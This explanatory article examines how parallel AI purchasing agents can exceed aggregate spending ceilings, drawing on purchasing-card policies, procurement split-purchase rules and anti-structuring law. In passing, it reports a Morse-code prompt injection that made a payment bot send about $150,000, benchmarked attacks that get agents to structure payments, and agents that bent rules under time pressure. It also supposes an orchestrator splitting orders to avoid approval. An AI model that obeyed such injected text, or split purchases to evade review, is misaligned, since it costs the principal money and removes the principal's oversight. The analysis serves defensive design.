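# How parallel AI agents can exceed spending and commitment caps together

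## Authority limits and the assumption of one agent acting in sequence

An authority limit is the amount that one person may spend, or promise to spend, on another's behalf without asking first. Organisations have long set such limits for employees who buy things, and they now set them for AI agents too. An AI agent here is software that uses an AI model to make purchases and commitments for a principal, the person or organisation that bears the cost.

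Suppose a firm lets an AI agent spend up to $1,000 a day on routine purchases. This is a per-agent cap, a limit that some system checks against the activity of one agent, running copy, session or credential, such as a card number. The firm also wants all its agents together to spend no more than $3,000 a day. This is an aggregate ceiling, a limit on the total that all of a principal's agents may spend or commit. On a busy day, the firm runs five copies of the agent at once. Each running copy, or instance, has the same model and instructions but no record of what the others are buying. Each instance spends $900, which is within its cap, but the total of $4,500 exceeds the firm's $3,000 ceiling.

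Nothing malfunctioned and no instance broke a rule. The firm intended a $3,000 limit, but no system compared a running total with it. The firm had assumed that a cap on one buyer would cap all its purchases. That assumption works well enough with employees, for ordinary reasons that people rarely write down.

### Agents that buy and agents that run in parallel

Both parts of the example existed by late 2026. Mastercard has released Agent Pay, which lets personal AI agents pay retailers and even parking tickets. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a video in which the maker of a granola bar gives an agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign. The $400 has to cover the advertising as well as the images, music and script.

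Much smaller purchases are far more common. Software can pay for online services automatically using a protocol called x402. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of x402 payments on the blockchain Base. In mid-2025 the running total stood at roughly 1,500 payments, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had passed 138 million. A developer puts money in an agent's wallet, and the agent pays as it works, with nobody approving each purchase.

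A study of Base, cited in EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026), found about 136.7 million settlements worth about $44 million, or roughly 32 cents each. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The researchers cautioned that their classifications do not establish the intent behind the payments. The figures are therefore good evidence that software makes many small payments unattended, but weak evidence that firms have handed their purchasing over to it. An agent that buys ten cents' worth of data at a time never reaches a limit of $1,000 per purchase, so only a limit on its running total can stop it.

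On 16 October 2026, OpenAI began letting eligible ChatGPT Pro subscribers send one request to several agents that work on it concurrently, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026). Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a similar feature in its coding environment, Antigravity, where one command starts a group of named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board. Neither is a purchasing product, but users who can start one agent can increasingly start several, and this includes agents with access to a wallet.

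### The limits organisations set for employees

Purchasing cards, which are credit cards that employers issue for small purchases, are a useful example of limits on human spending because public bodies publish the figures. The State of Georgia's *Statewide Purchasing Card Policy* (2026) sets several kinds of limit. A single purchase must be less than $5,000. A cardholder's purchases in one billing cycle must total less than $25,000, unless the state's purchasing division agrees in writing beforehand. The policy also limits purchases by category. A merchant's bank gives it a code for the type of goods or services it sells, and a purchase should be blocked at the point of sale if the merchant's code is not on the state's approved list, although merchants occasionally force a charge through. Agencies may also restrict the number of purchases in 24 hours.

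Someone other than the cardholder must also approve every purchase in advance, except in emergencies or when the purchase is unplanned, urgent and under $1,000.

A per-purchase limit caps each transaction, while a per-period limit caps total spending over a set time. The University of San Francisco's *Purchasing Card Policy* (2005), last updated in 2016, sets limits close to those in the running example: $1,000 per transaction, twelve transactions a day and $2,500 a month. The first two limits alone would allow a cardholder to spend $12,000 in a day, but the monthly limit blocks the third $1,000 purchase. A monthly limit of $5,000 or more requires a vice president's approval.

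For larger sums, organisations write a delegation schedule, a table of who may approve how much. Fanshawe College, in Canada, adopted one in February 2026 under which a buyer may sign for up to $100,000, a senior buyer for $250,000, a manager for $500,000 and the executive director of finance for $1 million. Anything above that goes to a vice president. Each limit sets how much can rest on one person's judgement before someone more senior has to review it.

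A schedule like this does not limit the total. The University of Otago's *Schedule of Financial Delegations* (2025) lets administrative staff make individual transactions under $5,000 (New Zealand dollars), heads of service divisions under $250,000 and deputy vice-chancellors under $1 million, with no personal monthly limit. An administrator could make forty purchases of $4,900, $196,000 in all, without exceeding the $5,000 limit. Otago prevents this by attaching the phrase "within approved budget" to nearly every figure. The budget is a separate control that belongs to the unit, not the person, so it limits what the unit spends in total. The firm with five instances limits each instance but has no such control on their combined total.

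Some designers of systems for AI agents have adopted, almost unchanged, the kinds of authority limits an employer might set for a junior buyer. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking who has authorised a transaction, gives a worked example in which an employee named Jane delegates payments to an agent. The agent has limits of $5,000 and $25,000, a list of approved vendors, and thresholds that trigger a biometric check, and it may not pass its authority to anyone else. When it prepares a $50,000 proposal for a new vendor, two authorised people have to approve it. Their approval covers only that transaction, and the same two limits apply to the agent's next proposal.

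### Spending and commitment

Spending happens when money leaves the principal's account, but a commitment happens when the principal becomes obliged to pay, which can be weeks or months earlier. Glasgow Caledonian University's *Delegated Authority Policy* (2024) treats the two as separate powers. Staff commit the university to expenditure through procurement and approve expenditure through accounts payable, and they need a further kind of authority to sign contracts. Otago also sets separate limits for contracts. A deputy vice-chancellor there may sign a contract worth up to $2.5 million, with a second signature, but any single operating transaction must stay under $1 million.

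The difference is easy to miss when an agent buys subscriptions quickly. Say one of the firm's instances signs up for a software service at $75 a month with a twelve-month minimum. The firm pays $75 that day and owes another $825. If the $1,000 cap applies only to money paid, the instance can take out thirteen such subscriptions, which cost $975 that day and $11,700 over the year. If the cap applies to commitments, it blocks the second subscription. A principal's exposure is the sum of what it has paid and what it may still have to pay under existing commitments. A careful principal wants to limit its exposure more than the day's payments.

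### Why a personal limit can stand in for a total

If *n* buyers each have a cap of *c*, together they can spend at most *n* × *c*. The caps therefore guarantee an aggregate ceiling *A* only if *n* × *c* ≤ *A*. For the firm, *c* is $1,000 and *A* is $3,000, so the guarantee holds for up to three instances without a separate check on the total. The total can reach $4,000 with four instances and $5,000 with five, so the caps permit the $4,500 in the example.

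A personal limit can also cap the total if the number of delegates stays small and known, or if someone involved can see the total and has a reason to care about it. This usually holds for employees because each one does one thing at a time, remembers earlier purchases, is costly to duplicate, answers personally for the result, and is one of a known number.

Software most completely breaks the premise that duplicating an agent is slow and expensive. Before a Georgia employee gets a card, the state requires a criminal background check and a credit check, the employee completes training, and a supervisor, the card administrator and the chief financial officer all approve the application. Each employee may hold only one active card and must be paid a salary, so no manager would go through this process five times to handle one busy day. Another instance of an AI agent uses some computing time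 and starts in seconds, and if it starts from the same configuration, it has the same $1,000 cap with nothing yet spent.

A spending limit assumes that a buyer makes one purchase at a time and remembers the total. A person with a $1,000 limit who has spent $900 by lunchtime knows that $100 is left, and can't be at two counters at once. People do forget, which is one reason to have the bank track spending over the billing cycle. Each of the firm's five instances may meet both assumptions, working through its list in order and keeping track of its own $900. The group doesn't meet them, because the instances run in parallel and have no shared memory of what they have spent.

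The credential an agent carries doesn't necessarily fill the gap either. *AIP* (2026) is a protocol in which agents prove their delegated authority with tokens, signed digital credentials that can include a budget. If agent A gives agent B a token with a budget of 50 cents, the budget is a ceiling for the token, not a running balance. The verifier checks that the declared budget isn't negative, but it doesn't add up what B has spent. The protocol's designers explicitly leave control of the total to the runtime, the software that runs the agents. That is a reasonable division of labour, but a principal would be wrong to treat the token's budget as a guaranteed limit on total spending.

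Human organisations also have a second person check purchases. Georgia's approver sees requests before the purchases happen, and may well notice if five cardholders ask for the same toner. The state requires agencies to limit how many cardholders one approver handles, for this sort of reason. Valdosta State University's *pcard program procedures* allow one supervisor to be responsible for three cards or 100 transactions per billing cycle, whichever is higher. Later checks are slower, with purchases entered in the general ledger within 30 days of the statement date and spending limits reviewed every year. Agents with their own wallets can act faster than all of these checks. In the Chainalysis figures that Grigera Naón reports, the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment had fallen to 18 minutes by the third quarter of 2026.

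Personal accountability doesn't work on software, even when only one instance is running. A Georgia employee who knowingly spends $500 or more of state money on personal purchases commits a felony that carries one to 20 years in prison, and an employee can lose the card or the job for lesser misuse. People with that much to lose have a reason to ask whether a purchase is all right even when it's within their limit. An instance has no job or criminal record, so the consequences fall on the principal or on whichever employee started the instance. A firm might happily accept this for one instance with a $1,000 daily cap, but five such instances put $5,000 a day at risk.

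These premises can fail for human staff too. The University of Louisville's *ProCard Program* (1998), revised in June 2026, sets default limits of $4,500 per transaction and $15,000 a month, but it also provides for cards that a responsible employee lets others use. Several people may then buy on one card, none of them knowing everything the others have bought, and only the responsible employee answers for every transaction. Georgia forbids this and treats any use by someone other than the named employee as misuse. At Louisville, the bank still counts all the purchases against one card, so the $15,000 limit holds however many people use it. Giving each new copy of an agent its own cap does more damage than sharing a card, because the count starts again from zero with each copy.

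Each Georgia agency has to plan for a maximum of 100 cards, so its head can easily calculate the worst case. Waivers aside, 100 cards at just under $25,000 come to just under $2.5 million a cycle, a large sum but one that is known and was chosen. The firm can do the same calculation only while it controls how many instances exist, and agents can start other agents. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) begins with a procurement agent that has a $500 limit and a coordinator that can create workers, which then create specialists, so no single agent can track the remaining budget locally. Even counting the agents can mislead. When a worker crashes, a retry may rebuild it under a new process identity, and a system that keeps its caps per process then counts one more buyer than the firm intended.

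## How agents within their own caps exceed a total

If nobody controls how many instances run, the firm's $1,000 caps don't limit the total. Fifty instances could spend $50,000 in a day, and a check on any one of them would show that it stayed within its limit.

The individual caps don't give much warning either. If five instances spend at the same pace, they use up the firm's $3,000 when each has spent $600 and still has $400 left under its own cap.

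### Ways past the ceiling

Agents within their own caps exceed a total most simply when no system adds up what they spend. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a cumulative sum violation. In its example, a single agent needs approval for purchases over $100 and may not spend more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each of which passes the $100 check, and spends $270. One agent is enough for this failure, but running several makes it happen faster and leaves no single buyer who might have kept count. This is how the firm's $4,500 comes about.

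Suppose the firm tries to fix that by keeping a running total that every instance reads before it buys. Two instances read the total at the same moment, when it stands at $2,500. Each sees $500 left and spends $400, which brings the total to $3,300. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which simultaneous operations finish. It can happen whenever there is a gap between reading the total and updating it.

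Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the problem with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units, worth $0.0006 in AI model fees. Each agent checked that its estimated cost of 31 units would fit, called the model, and then recorded the actual cost of 23 units. All three checked the budget before any of them had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69 units in each of the 30 trials. Khan then put a lock on the budget, so only one agent at a time could check it and set money aside, and the overspending stopped. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the overspending happens but not how often it occurs in practice. Without the lock, agents overspend only when their actual costs add up to more than the budget, so the flaw can go unnoticed for months until someone adds another agent.

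A refund can also make a balance wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* describes a coordinator that is authorized to make two payments and assigns one to each of two workers. Worker B pays. Worker A sends its payment, but the confirmation gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back A's authority to pay, and gives it to B. B pays again, and then A's original payment goes through. Three payments go out on authority for two, even though the coordinator divided its budget correctly.

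When an AI agent starts other agents, each new agent may have its own budget. The agent that starts the others and hands them tasks is called an orchestrator, and the others are called sub-agents. Suppose a firm runs one orchestrator with a $1,000 cap, and it starts four sub-agents that each get the same cap by default. Unless the system deducts their budgets from the orchestrator's, the amount at risk rises from $1,000 to $5,000 without anyone deciding to raise it. If each sub-agent starts four more in the same way, there are 21 agents and $21,000 at risk.

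Finally, replacing a session or mandate can restart the spending count. A mandate is a recorded grant of authority to an agent, with its limits. If a system counts spending per mandate or per session, replacing either one resets the count to zero. Under a daily cap of $1,000, an instance might spend $900 in the morning, lose its session at noon, and spend another $900 in a new session that afternoon. It would have spent $1,800 that day, even though no two copies ran at once. The reasons for a replacement can be routine, such as an expired login or a correction to the list of approved vendors.

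A firm can close one of these gaps and leave the others open. A lock on the shared balance doesn't limit the total if each new session gets a new balance. It also doesn't cover spending that happens elsewhere. Khan notes that session budgets on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, can't enforce a total across several providers.

### Why separate checks cannot protect a shared budget

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) considers any group of two or more agents that share a budget *B* of at least one unit, where each agent checks only its own spending. Heng's proposition is that two of them can make purchases that are each valid from the same starting point but together exceed *B*. In Heng's example, the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent. Two agents each spend 6, which is less than 10, but their total is 12.

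The example is nearly the whole proof. The proposition shows that overspending is possible, not that it is likely, and it assumes that each agent may draw on the entire budget. If each had a fixed quota of 5, neither could spend 6. But quotas prevent overspending only if they add up to no more than the budget. The firm's five caps are in effect quotas that total $5,000, which exceeds its $3,000 ceiling.

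A natural way to prevent this is to show every agent the total and trust each one to stop before the team exceeds it. Heng tested this on TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier work on a task together. In the task with the shared budget, the team could run 20 commands in all. Every agent used GPT-6 Sol, and Heng ran each arrangement five times on this task.

| Arrangement | Runs over 20 commands |
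|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas: 14 for the executor, 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

The ordinary teams issued between 57 and 72 commands. Showing them the count lowered the median from 70 to 29, but most runs still exceeded the limit of 20. When software enforced the limit, it refused between 1 and 32 attempts per run, and every run stopped at 20 commands. Average progress on the task did not fall.

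In an earlier round of the same study, Heng installed a guard that counted entries in a ledger internal to the task, but the limit that mattered was on shell commands. Teams issued 22 to 67 shell commands with the guard running. A firm could easily make the same mistake by counting purchase orders when it means to limit dollars.

That experiment was small, with one model and five runs per arrangement, and it limited commands rather than money. The closest test with money suggests that agents don't take a dollar limit more seriously. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a customer service department in which agents with five different roles dealt with the same customer in turn. Each agent could approve up to $20 in compensation alone, and company policy capped the customer's total at $40. The agents could look up both the policy and the earlier payments.

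The total exceeded the $40 cap in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those, several agents made individually permitted payments that together exceeded it. In about 69% of the 48, the agent whose payment crossed the cap could already see the earlier total, but only one acknowledged the cap. These contacts came one after another, so a race condition can't explain the result. The agents had different roles and were not copies of each other, but there is no obvious reason copies would be better at noticing a limit that none of them had the job of enforcing.

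Even an agent that tries to calculate how much is left may get it wrong. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, includes one where an agent pays suppliers from a $40,000 credit facility. After money already drawn, existing drafts and a reservation, $7,686.22 remained. All 32 attempts instructed payments above that amount, 31 of them for $19,000, which is the result of leaving out the $11,313.78 already drawn. In the attempt that the researchers inspected, the agent had looked up the drawn amount but didn't subtract it. The agent in this task worked alone, and if a firm relies on five agents to each do this calculation, any of them can make the same mistake.

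### Copies that act alike

Five human buyers who see the same low-stock notice will probably not all order toner within the minute. One may be at lunch, another may assume that a colleague has dealt with it, and another may remember a box in the cupboard. Five instances of an AI agent have the same model, instructions and notice, so if ordering $900 of toner is sensible for one, it is sensible for all five. They don't need to coordinate to make the same decision. Randomness in a model's output may change only the wording of an order, not the decision to place it.

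Some experimental evidence supports this. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a simulated asset market that economists have long used with people. The models' final portfolios varied less in value than people's usually do, which suggests less variety in strategy. The study used models from early 2025 or before, and similar final values don't prove that the models made identical trades.

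Heng reports a more recent result from a companion study. Claude Haiku 5.5 saw a log of changes to a shared setting, with the last entry hidden, and had to name the current version out of three possibilities. In 76 of 80 tasks it assumed that the hidden entry had changed nothing, and it was wrong each time. Random guessing would have got about 27 of the 80 right. So when information is missing, separate runs of one model may all fill the gap in the same way. Each of the firm's instances is missing information about what the other four are buying.

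How seriously to take the worst case depends on whether the instances decide independently. Suppose each instance has a one-in-ten chance of spending $900 on a given day and otherwise buys nothing. The total passes $3,000 only if at least four of them buy. If they decide independently, that happens on about one day in 2,200. If they all react to the same notice in the same way, it happens on one day in ten. A manager who has only supervised people could reasonably regard *n* × *c* as a theoretical maximum, but copies of the same agent may reach it routinely.

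### Overruns on record

The largest collection of real cases is Khan's catalogue of 63 confirmed incidents in which AI agents overran a budget. Khan drew them from public bug reports on 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. The costs are fees for running AI models, and none of the incidents involved a purchasing agent buying too much. The largest was about $2,150 for a single user, and another user lost $235 in four days. Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before at least one user paid for it.

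Parallel agents account for a minority of the 63 incidents. Khan sorted these by main mechanism, together with 47 related entries such as feature requests and gaps that developers had acknowledged. Of the 110 entries, 27 were retry loops, in which software keeps repeating a failed step, and 11 were what Khan calls delegation fan-out, in which an agent hands work to several others that draw on one budget. There is no separate breakdown for the 63 incidents, so fan-out was the main mechanism in at most 11 of them. That figure is uncertain because two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

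Khan also found reports by searching for words like "budget" and "runaway", so while the catalogue shows that these failures recur across projects, it can't show how common they are. It would miss any that companies kept private.

Agents have lost much larger sums in single payments. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two cases. In one, an attacker hid a transfer instruction in Morse code and had the chatbot Grok decode it, which caused a connected payment bot to send away about $150,000 in cryptocurrency. In the other, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and the agent sent its entire holding of one token, which its operator valued at about $450,000. An ordinary cap on each payment could have stopped both payments.

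No public account appears to describe a firm whose parallel purchasing agents overspent a ceiling as they do in the running example. The concern rests on arithmetic, experiments, and the smaller software bills in Khan's catalogue. The mechanism is not in doubt, but there seem to be too few deployments to establish how often it will happen.

### Whom the cap protects

The overrun in the running example is accidental. The firm set both limits for its own benefit, its agents happened to run at the same time, and the firm bears the cost. Because the cap protects the firm from its own agents, the firm has a strong reason to install a better one.

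A principal can also use copies to get round a limit that someone else set. Suppose a retailer allows two games consoles per customer, and the firm has five instances buy two each through separate accounts. The limit is there to protect the retailer and its other customers. They can't rely on the firm's own controls, because the firm gains from the breach.

A more serious version is structuring, which means dividing transactions to stay below a legal reporting threshold that helps authorities trace money. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which an attacker persuades a financial agent to split a large remittance this way. Across the benchmark's 31 scenarios, the average attack success rate ranged from 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% against Qwen3-Max. Those models are now about a year old or more. The benchmark tests whether an agent will go along with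 someone else's scheme, so it is weak evidence about whether an agent would come up with one itself.

An agent might also split a purchase without being asked to. Suppose an orchestrator needs $1,800 of software licences and any purchase above $1,000 requires approval. It could ask for approval, or it could have two sub-agents spend $900 each. The cap is there to let the firm review a large purchase before it happens. Even if the firm would have approved the licences, it loses the chance to review such purchases if the agent learns to avoid asking.

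Payment records alone may not distinguish these cases, since all of them can look like a series of $900 purchases. The cases differ in what the principal instructed and what the agent was doing when it chose the amounts.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test directly whether models split purchases to avoid approval. The nearest evidence is about refunds. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gave support agents a limit of $500 per refund and a $1,200 request that they were supposed to escalate. In 9 of 60 trials, the agent issued a partial refund within its limit, although the customer had not agreed to one. No refund exceeded $500. A partial refund is only one part of a split payment, and the agents may have been trying to help. Still, they took the largest action the limit allowed without asking, which is close to splitting.

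*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) suggests when an agent might go further. Under time pressure, agents whose permitted options had all failed began to treat a firm rule as a guideline. Without time pressure, agents in the same situation refused to break the rule and explained why. The test did not involve purchases, but an agent that has an urgent order and can't reach its approver is in a similar position.

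Splitting a payment is not in itself evidence of evasion. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) describes a payment that exceeds the threshold at which the buyer must prove where the money came from. A compliance agent proposes splitting it in two, pays the part that already meets the conditions, and locks the rest in escrow until the buyer supplies the proof. The system records the whole amount and the missing evidence from the start, so the split delays part of the payment without hiding the full amount.

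## Split purchases in procurement

Government auditors say a buyer is splitting a purchase when the buyer divides one known need into smaller orders, each below a spending limit or below the amount at which the rules require competition. An orchestrator does the same when it turns an $1,800 licence order into two $900 orders so that neither needs approval. Public bodies have had to decide which orders count as one purchase, and a firm with five purchasing agents could use their criteria.

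US federal employees make most small purchases by card. If a purchase is small enough to count as a micro-purchase, the buyer doesn't need competing quotes as long as the price seems reasonable. For a larger purchase, the buyer normally has to post a public request or ask at least three suppliers. Congress also exempted micro-purchases from parts of the Buy American Act and the Small Business Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. A buyer can avoid all of these requirements by splitting a larger order into micro-purchases. Many of the splits that auditors find involve ordinary items such as office chairs, which suggests that the usual motive is convenience, not theft.

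### The current rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs purchasing by US federal agencies, and the government began rewriting it in 2025. Part 12 of the new version, titled *FAR Overhaul* online, covers commercial products and services. It forbids agencies to divide requirements whose total value exceeds a threshold "merely to permit use of a specific procedure". A requirement is something the agency needs, however many orders it takes to get it. Part 13 has a parallel ban for products and services with no commercial version.

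A final rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the micro-purchase threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025, with higher thresholds for some special cases. The simplified acquisition threshold, below which agencies can use lighter procedures, rose from $250,000 to $350,000 on the same day, according to George Mason University's *FAROut September 15, 2025* (2025). An $18,000 laptop purchase is above the micro-purchase threshold, so an office can't split it into two $9,000 orders just to avoid asking for quotes.

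The old text named the micro-purchase threshold explicitly. The new Part 12 refers loosely to thresholds "in this subpart", although the micro-purchase rules are in a separate subpart. A lawyer might dispute whether that wording covers the micro-purchase threshold, but agencies' own card policies also forbid splitting. The new text is not yet a formal regulation. Virtually all agencies have adopted it through official deviations from the old text, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Contracting officers at the Department of Defense have had to use the new Part 12 since 1 February 2026. The FAR Council proposed the formal versions of both parts on 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October.

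The European Union has a similar rule for much larger contracts. Its 2014 procurement directive, in the title headed *Scope, Definitions and General Principles*, forbids a public body to subdivide a procurement "with the effect of" taking it outside the directive, unless objective reasons justify the division. The test is the effect of the division rather than the buyer's purpose, as in the American "merely to" wording. The European Central Bank (2016), however, forbids subdividing its own contracts "with the intention of" avoiding its procedures.

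The difference matters for AI agents because auditors often can't establish why an agent chose five small orders, but can easily see that the orders avoided a review. A firm that wants to protect its approval limit would do better to copy the directive's wording.

### One requirement, several buyers

The FAR's ban has no exception for orders placed by different people. If two cardholders each buy half of what one office needs so that both orders stay below the threshold, they have split the purchase, even though each has stayed within their own limit.

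FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* says the Commerce Department's inspector general found that a manager had five employees split the payments on monthly telecommunications invoices across their purchase cards. In another case at the department, two cardholders appeared to have split a purchase. The case with five employees closely resembles an orchestrator with five sub-agents, because one person knew the full amount and gave each of the others a part of it to pay.

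Auditors decide whether orders belong to a single requirement by looking at what the orders were for. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), on the US National Archives, found two charges from the same merchant one minute apart, for $3,209.77 and $2,584.94. The charges covered items from two locations in Los Angeles, which could explain why there were two. But a single truck carried everything to one presidential library, and both charges were covered by one requisition (the internal request to buy) and invoiced together. The auditors counted them as one purchase of $5,794.71, which exceeded the cardholder's limit of $5,000 per purchase.

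### Hard cases

Suppose two offices of the same agency each order $9,000 of laptops on the same day, unaware of each other's order. The total is above $15,000, but nobody divided a purchase. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Government Purchase Card* (2024) quotes the Agriculture Department's definition of a split, which refers to a requirement known at the time of the purchase. Each office knew only its own requirement, so this probably isn't a split under the American rule.

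The European directive instead requires a public body made up of several units to estimate the value of a procurement across all of them, unless a unit is independently responsible for its own purchasing. The body has a duty to find out the total, so not knowing it is no excuse. This rule is more useful for a firm with parallel agents. Its instances are in the same position as the two offices, and none of them is independent in a way that matters to the firm, since they all spend its money.

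A need can also grow. An office might buy $9,000 of laptops on Monday for its current staff, then learn on Thursday that a new team is arriving and buy $9,000 more. If nobody could have known about the team on Monday, there were two requirements. The buyer is usually the best witness to what the office knew, but has a reason to say that the second need came as a surprise. The time between orders helps to settle the question, because few needs grow within minutes. In an audit of a veterans' medical center that FEDweek also reports, a cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, just below the $3,000 limit, and bought more 22 minutes later.

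It is harder to claim that a recurring need was unforeseen. *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards* looked at a regional network of veterans' hospitals that kept buying restroom supplies after the contract for them expired, which turned routine purchases into splits. The cardholders didn't clearly understand what a split was, and the approving officials didn't question purchases that looked the same year after year. TenderWolf's *Getting Started* explains that European buyers deal with recurring needs by adding up similar contracts over either the past twelve months or the next twelve. An agent that buys toner every week could pass a check on each order for a whole year, so a firm would need a time window like this as well as a definition of a split.

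Suppose a firm needs 50 chairs at $90 each, $4,500 in all, and an orchestrator tells each of five AI sub-agents to buy ten. Each order is $900, under the $1,000 cap, but the 50 chairs are one requirement, and the orchestrator had all the details. If it divided the order to avoid asking for approval, it split the purchase. The American wording may not cover an order divided to finish sooner, because the orchestrator didn't act merely to get under the limit. In both cases, the firm has lost its chance to review a $4,500 purchase.

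Without an orchestrator, five instances may each order the same $900 of toner, as in the earlier example of the low-stock notice. This is duplication rather than a split, because nobody divided a requirement. Grouping the orders by requirement would still expose the mistake, since four of them serve a need that the first had already met.

The five instances could also spend $900 each on unrelated things, such as toner, courier services, software, printing and safety gear. An auditor looking for splits would rightly pass all five purchases because they meet separate requirements, but the firm would still have spent $4,500 against a ceiling of $3,000. Rules against splitting don't cap total spending because they protect only the threshold at which someone reviews a purchase.

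### How auditors find splits

Auditors can't read every receipt, so they search card records for obvious patterns, such as several charges from the same vendor on the same day or amounts just under the limit. The bed cable purchases fit both patterns. But a search for amounts near the limit would have missed the National Archives shipment, because neither charge came close to $5,000. Adding up related charges and comparing the sum with the limit is more reliable, if the software groups the right charges together.

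*Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency Purchase Card Project* (2018), an audit of the Social Security Administration by its Office of the Inspector General, covered 38,468 transactions worth about $18.6 million, made by 2,343 cardholders over six months. A data-mining tool applied nine tests for risks such as weekend purchases, sales tax that the government shouldn't have paid, and charges to closed accounts. The test for split purchases looked for purchases by the same cardholder from the same vendor on the same day that totaled more than $3,500, the micro-purchase threshold at the time.

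The tool marked 8,494 transactions as high-risk, which is 22% of all of them. The auditors took the top quarter of these and selected 46 to examine by hand. They found that 42 complied with the agency's policies, and that four belonged to possible splits:

| Purchase | Charges | Total | Confirmed as a split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive chairs | 2 | $4,493 | Yes |
| Interpreter services | 7 | $11,590 | Yes |
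| Extra heating, cleaning and building work by a landlord | 4 | $5,667 | No |
| Oversized chairs | 3 | $3,958 | Yes |

The problem with the landlord's charges was instead that staff had used one year's money to pay for services the agency had contracted for in the previous year.

The audit doesn't give a separate false-positive rate for splits. The figure of 42 out of 46 isn't that rate, because the tool may have marked many of the 42 for a weekend date or a sales tax charge. Software narrowed 38,468 transactions to a list that was still far too long to check by hand, and most of what the auditors did check was fine. A careful human reading of the four suspected splits was still wrong about one.

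The test also could not catch two people who split a purchase between them, because it required the same cardholder. It would have missed the Commerce Department manager's five employees, or five AI agents with a card each. Dropping that condition and grouping charges by vendor and day across the whole organisation would fix this. But it would also flag the two offices that innocently bought laptops on the same day, and somebody would have to examine those purchases.

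That person soon runs out of time. In Maryland, Prince George's County Council's *Performance Audit Office of Procurement Purchasing Card Program* (2025) reviewed 13 of 123 possible splits from one fiscal year. Officials at the Agriculture Department had software for spotting unusual spending patterns, but one of them told the inspectors that the program coordinators may not have made full use of it.

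None of these audits establishes how common splitting is, because their figures depend heavily on which purchases the auditors chose to examine. The USDA Office of Inspector General found potential splits in 4 of 200 sampled transactions, or 2%. The audit of the veterans' medical center found potential splits in 37 of 130, or 28%, but projected about 100 unauthorised purchases among 5,100, so its sample presumably included a disproportionate share of suspicious ones.

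### What carries over to parallel agents

The most useful idea for a firm with AI agents is to count purchases together if they meet the same need, no matter which agent makes them. The firm could give each need a requisition number and require agents to attach it to every order. Software could then add up the orders under each number and send the total for approval once it passed $1,000. If five sub-agents each bought ten chairs to meet the same need, their orders would share one number and total $4,500. The National Archives auditors grouped purchases by requisition in much the same way, but only after the money had been spent.

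This works only if somebody knows the whole requirement and records it honestly. An orchestrator that divides an order is well placed to do both, but like a human manager, it could also split the order into five requisitions. If five instances act separately on the same notice, each might open a requisition for the same toner, and the system would record five small needs. A firm could reduce this duplication by having one system open all requisitions, so that a second request for toner would reach the system that already held the first. The firm would still have to decide whether paper and toner are one need or two, and procurement officials have never found a formula for that.

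The other weakness is delay. The Social Security purchases took place between October 2016 and March 2017, the auditors passed the suspected splits to the agency in August, and staff had not finished dealing with them by the following February. At the Agriculture Department, inspectors were still waiting for a decision on their four about two years after the last of the purchases. Such delays may be tolerable when a cardholder buys a few chairs, but five agents can overspend in a day, and finding the problem months later won't recover the money, so the firm also needs checks before payment.

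Audits do not reliably change behaviour either. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported possible splits in 2010 and 2016 and found more in 2018. The NARA Office of Inspector General recommended in 2019 that approving officials look for splits, and the agency had not acted on this by August 2025. An audit finding will not change how AI agents behave unless someone changes their instructions, tools or model.

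Agents could still be easier to audit than people in one respect, because an orchestrator usually has to write down its sub-agents' tasks. The National Archives auditors had to piece the requirement together from a truck, an invoice and a requisition. If a firm keeps its orchestrator's messages, an auditor can read that each of five sub-agents was told to buy ten of the same 50 chairs. If the five instances were started separately, there are no such messages, and the auditor has to infer their common need from what they bought.

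## Anti-structuring law and its requirement of intent

Banks in the United States must report large cash transactions to the government. Some customers divide their deposits to avoid the report, much as an office might split a purchase to avoid asking for quotes. The law requires banks to add up a customer's transactions regardless of why the customer made several, but dividing them is a crime only if the customer does it to avoid a report.

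### Cash reports

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash, according to *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The report goes to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that deals with financial crime. Congress created the reporting system in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks.

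The rule covers only physical cash, so the card and wallet payments that AI agents make don't trigger these reports. An agent could come under the rule if it directed people who carry cash, for example by booking couriers. For most firms, the law is useful as a model for handling many small transactions that may belong together.

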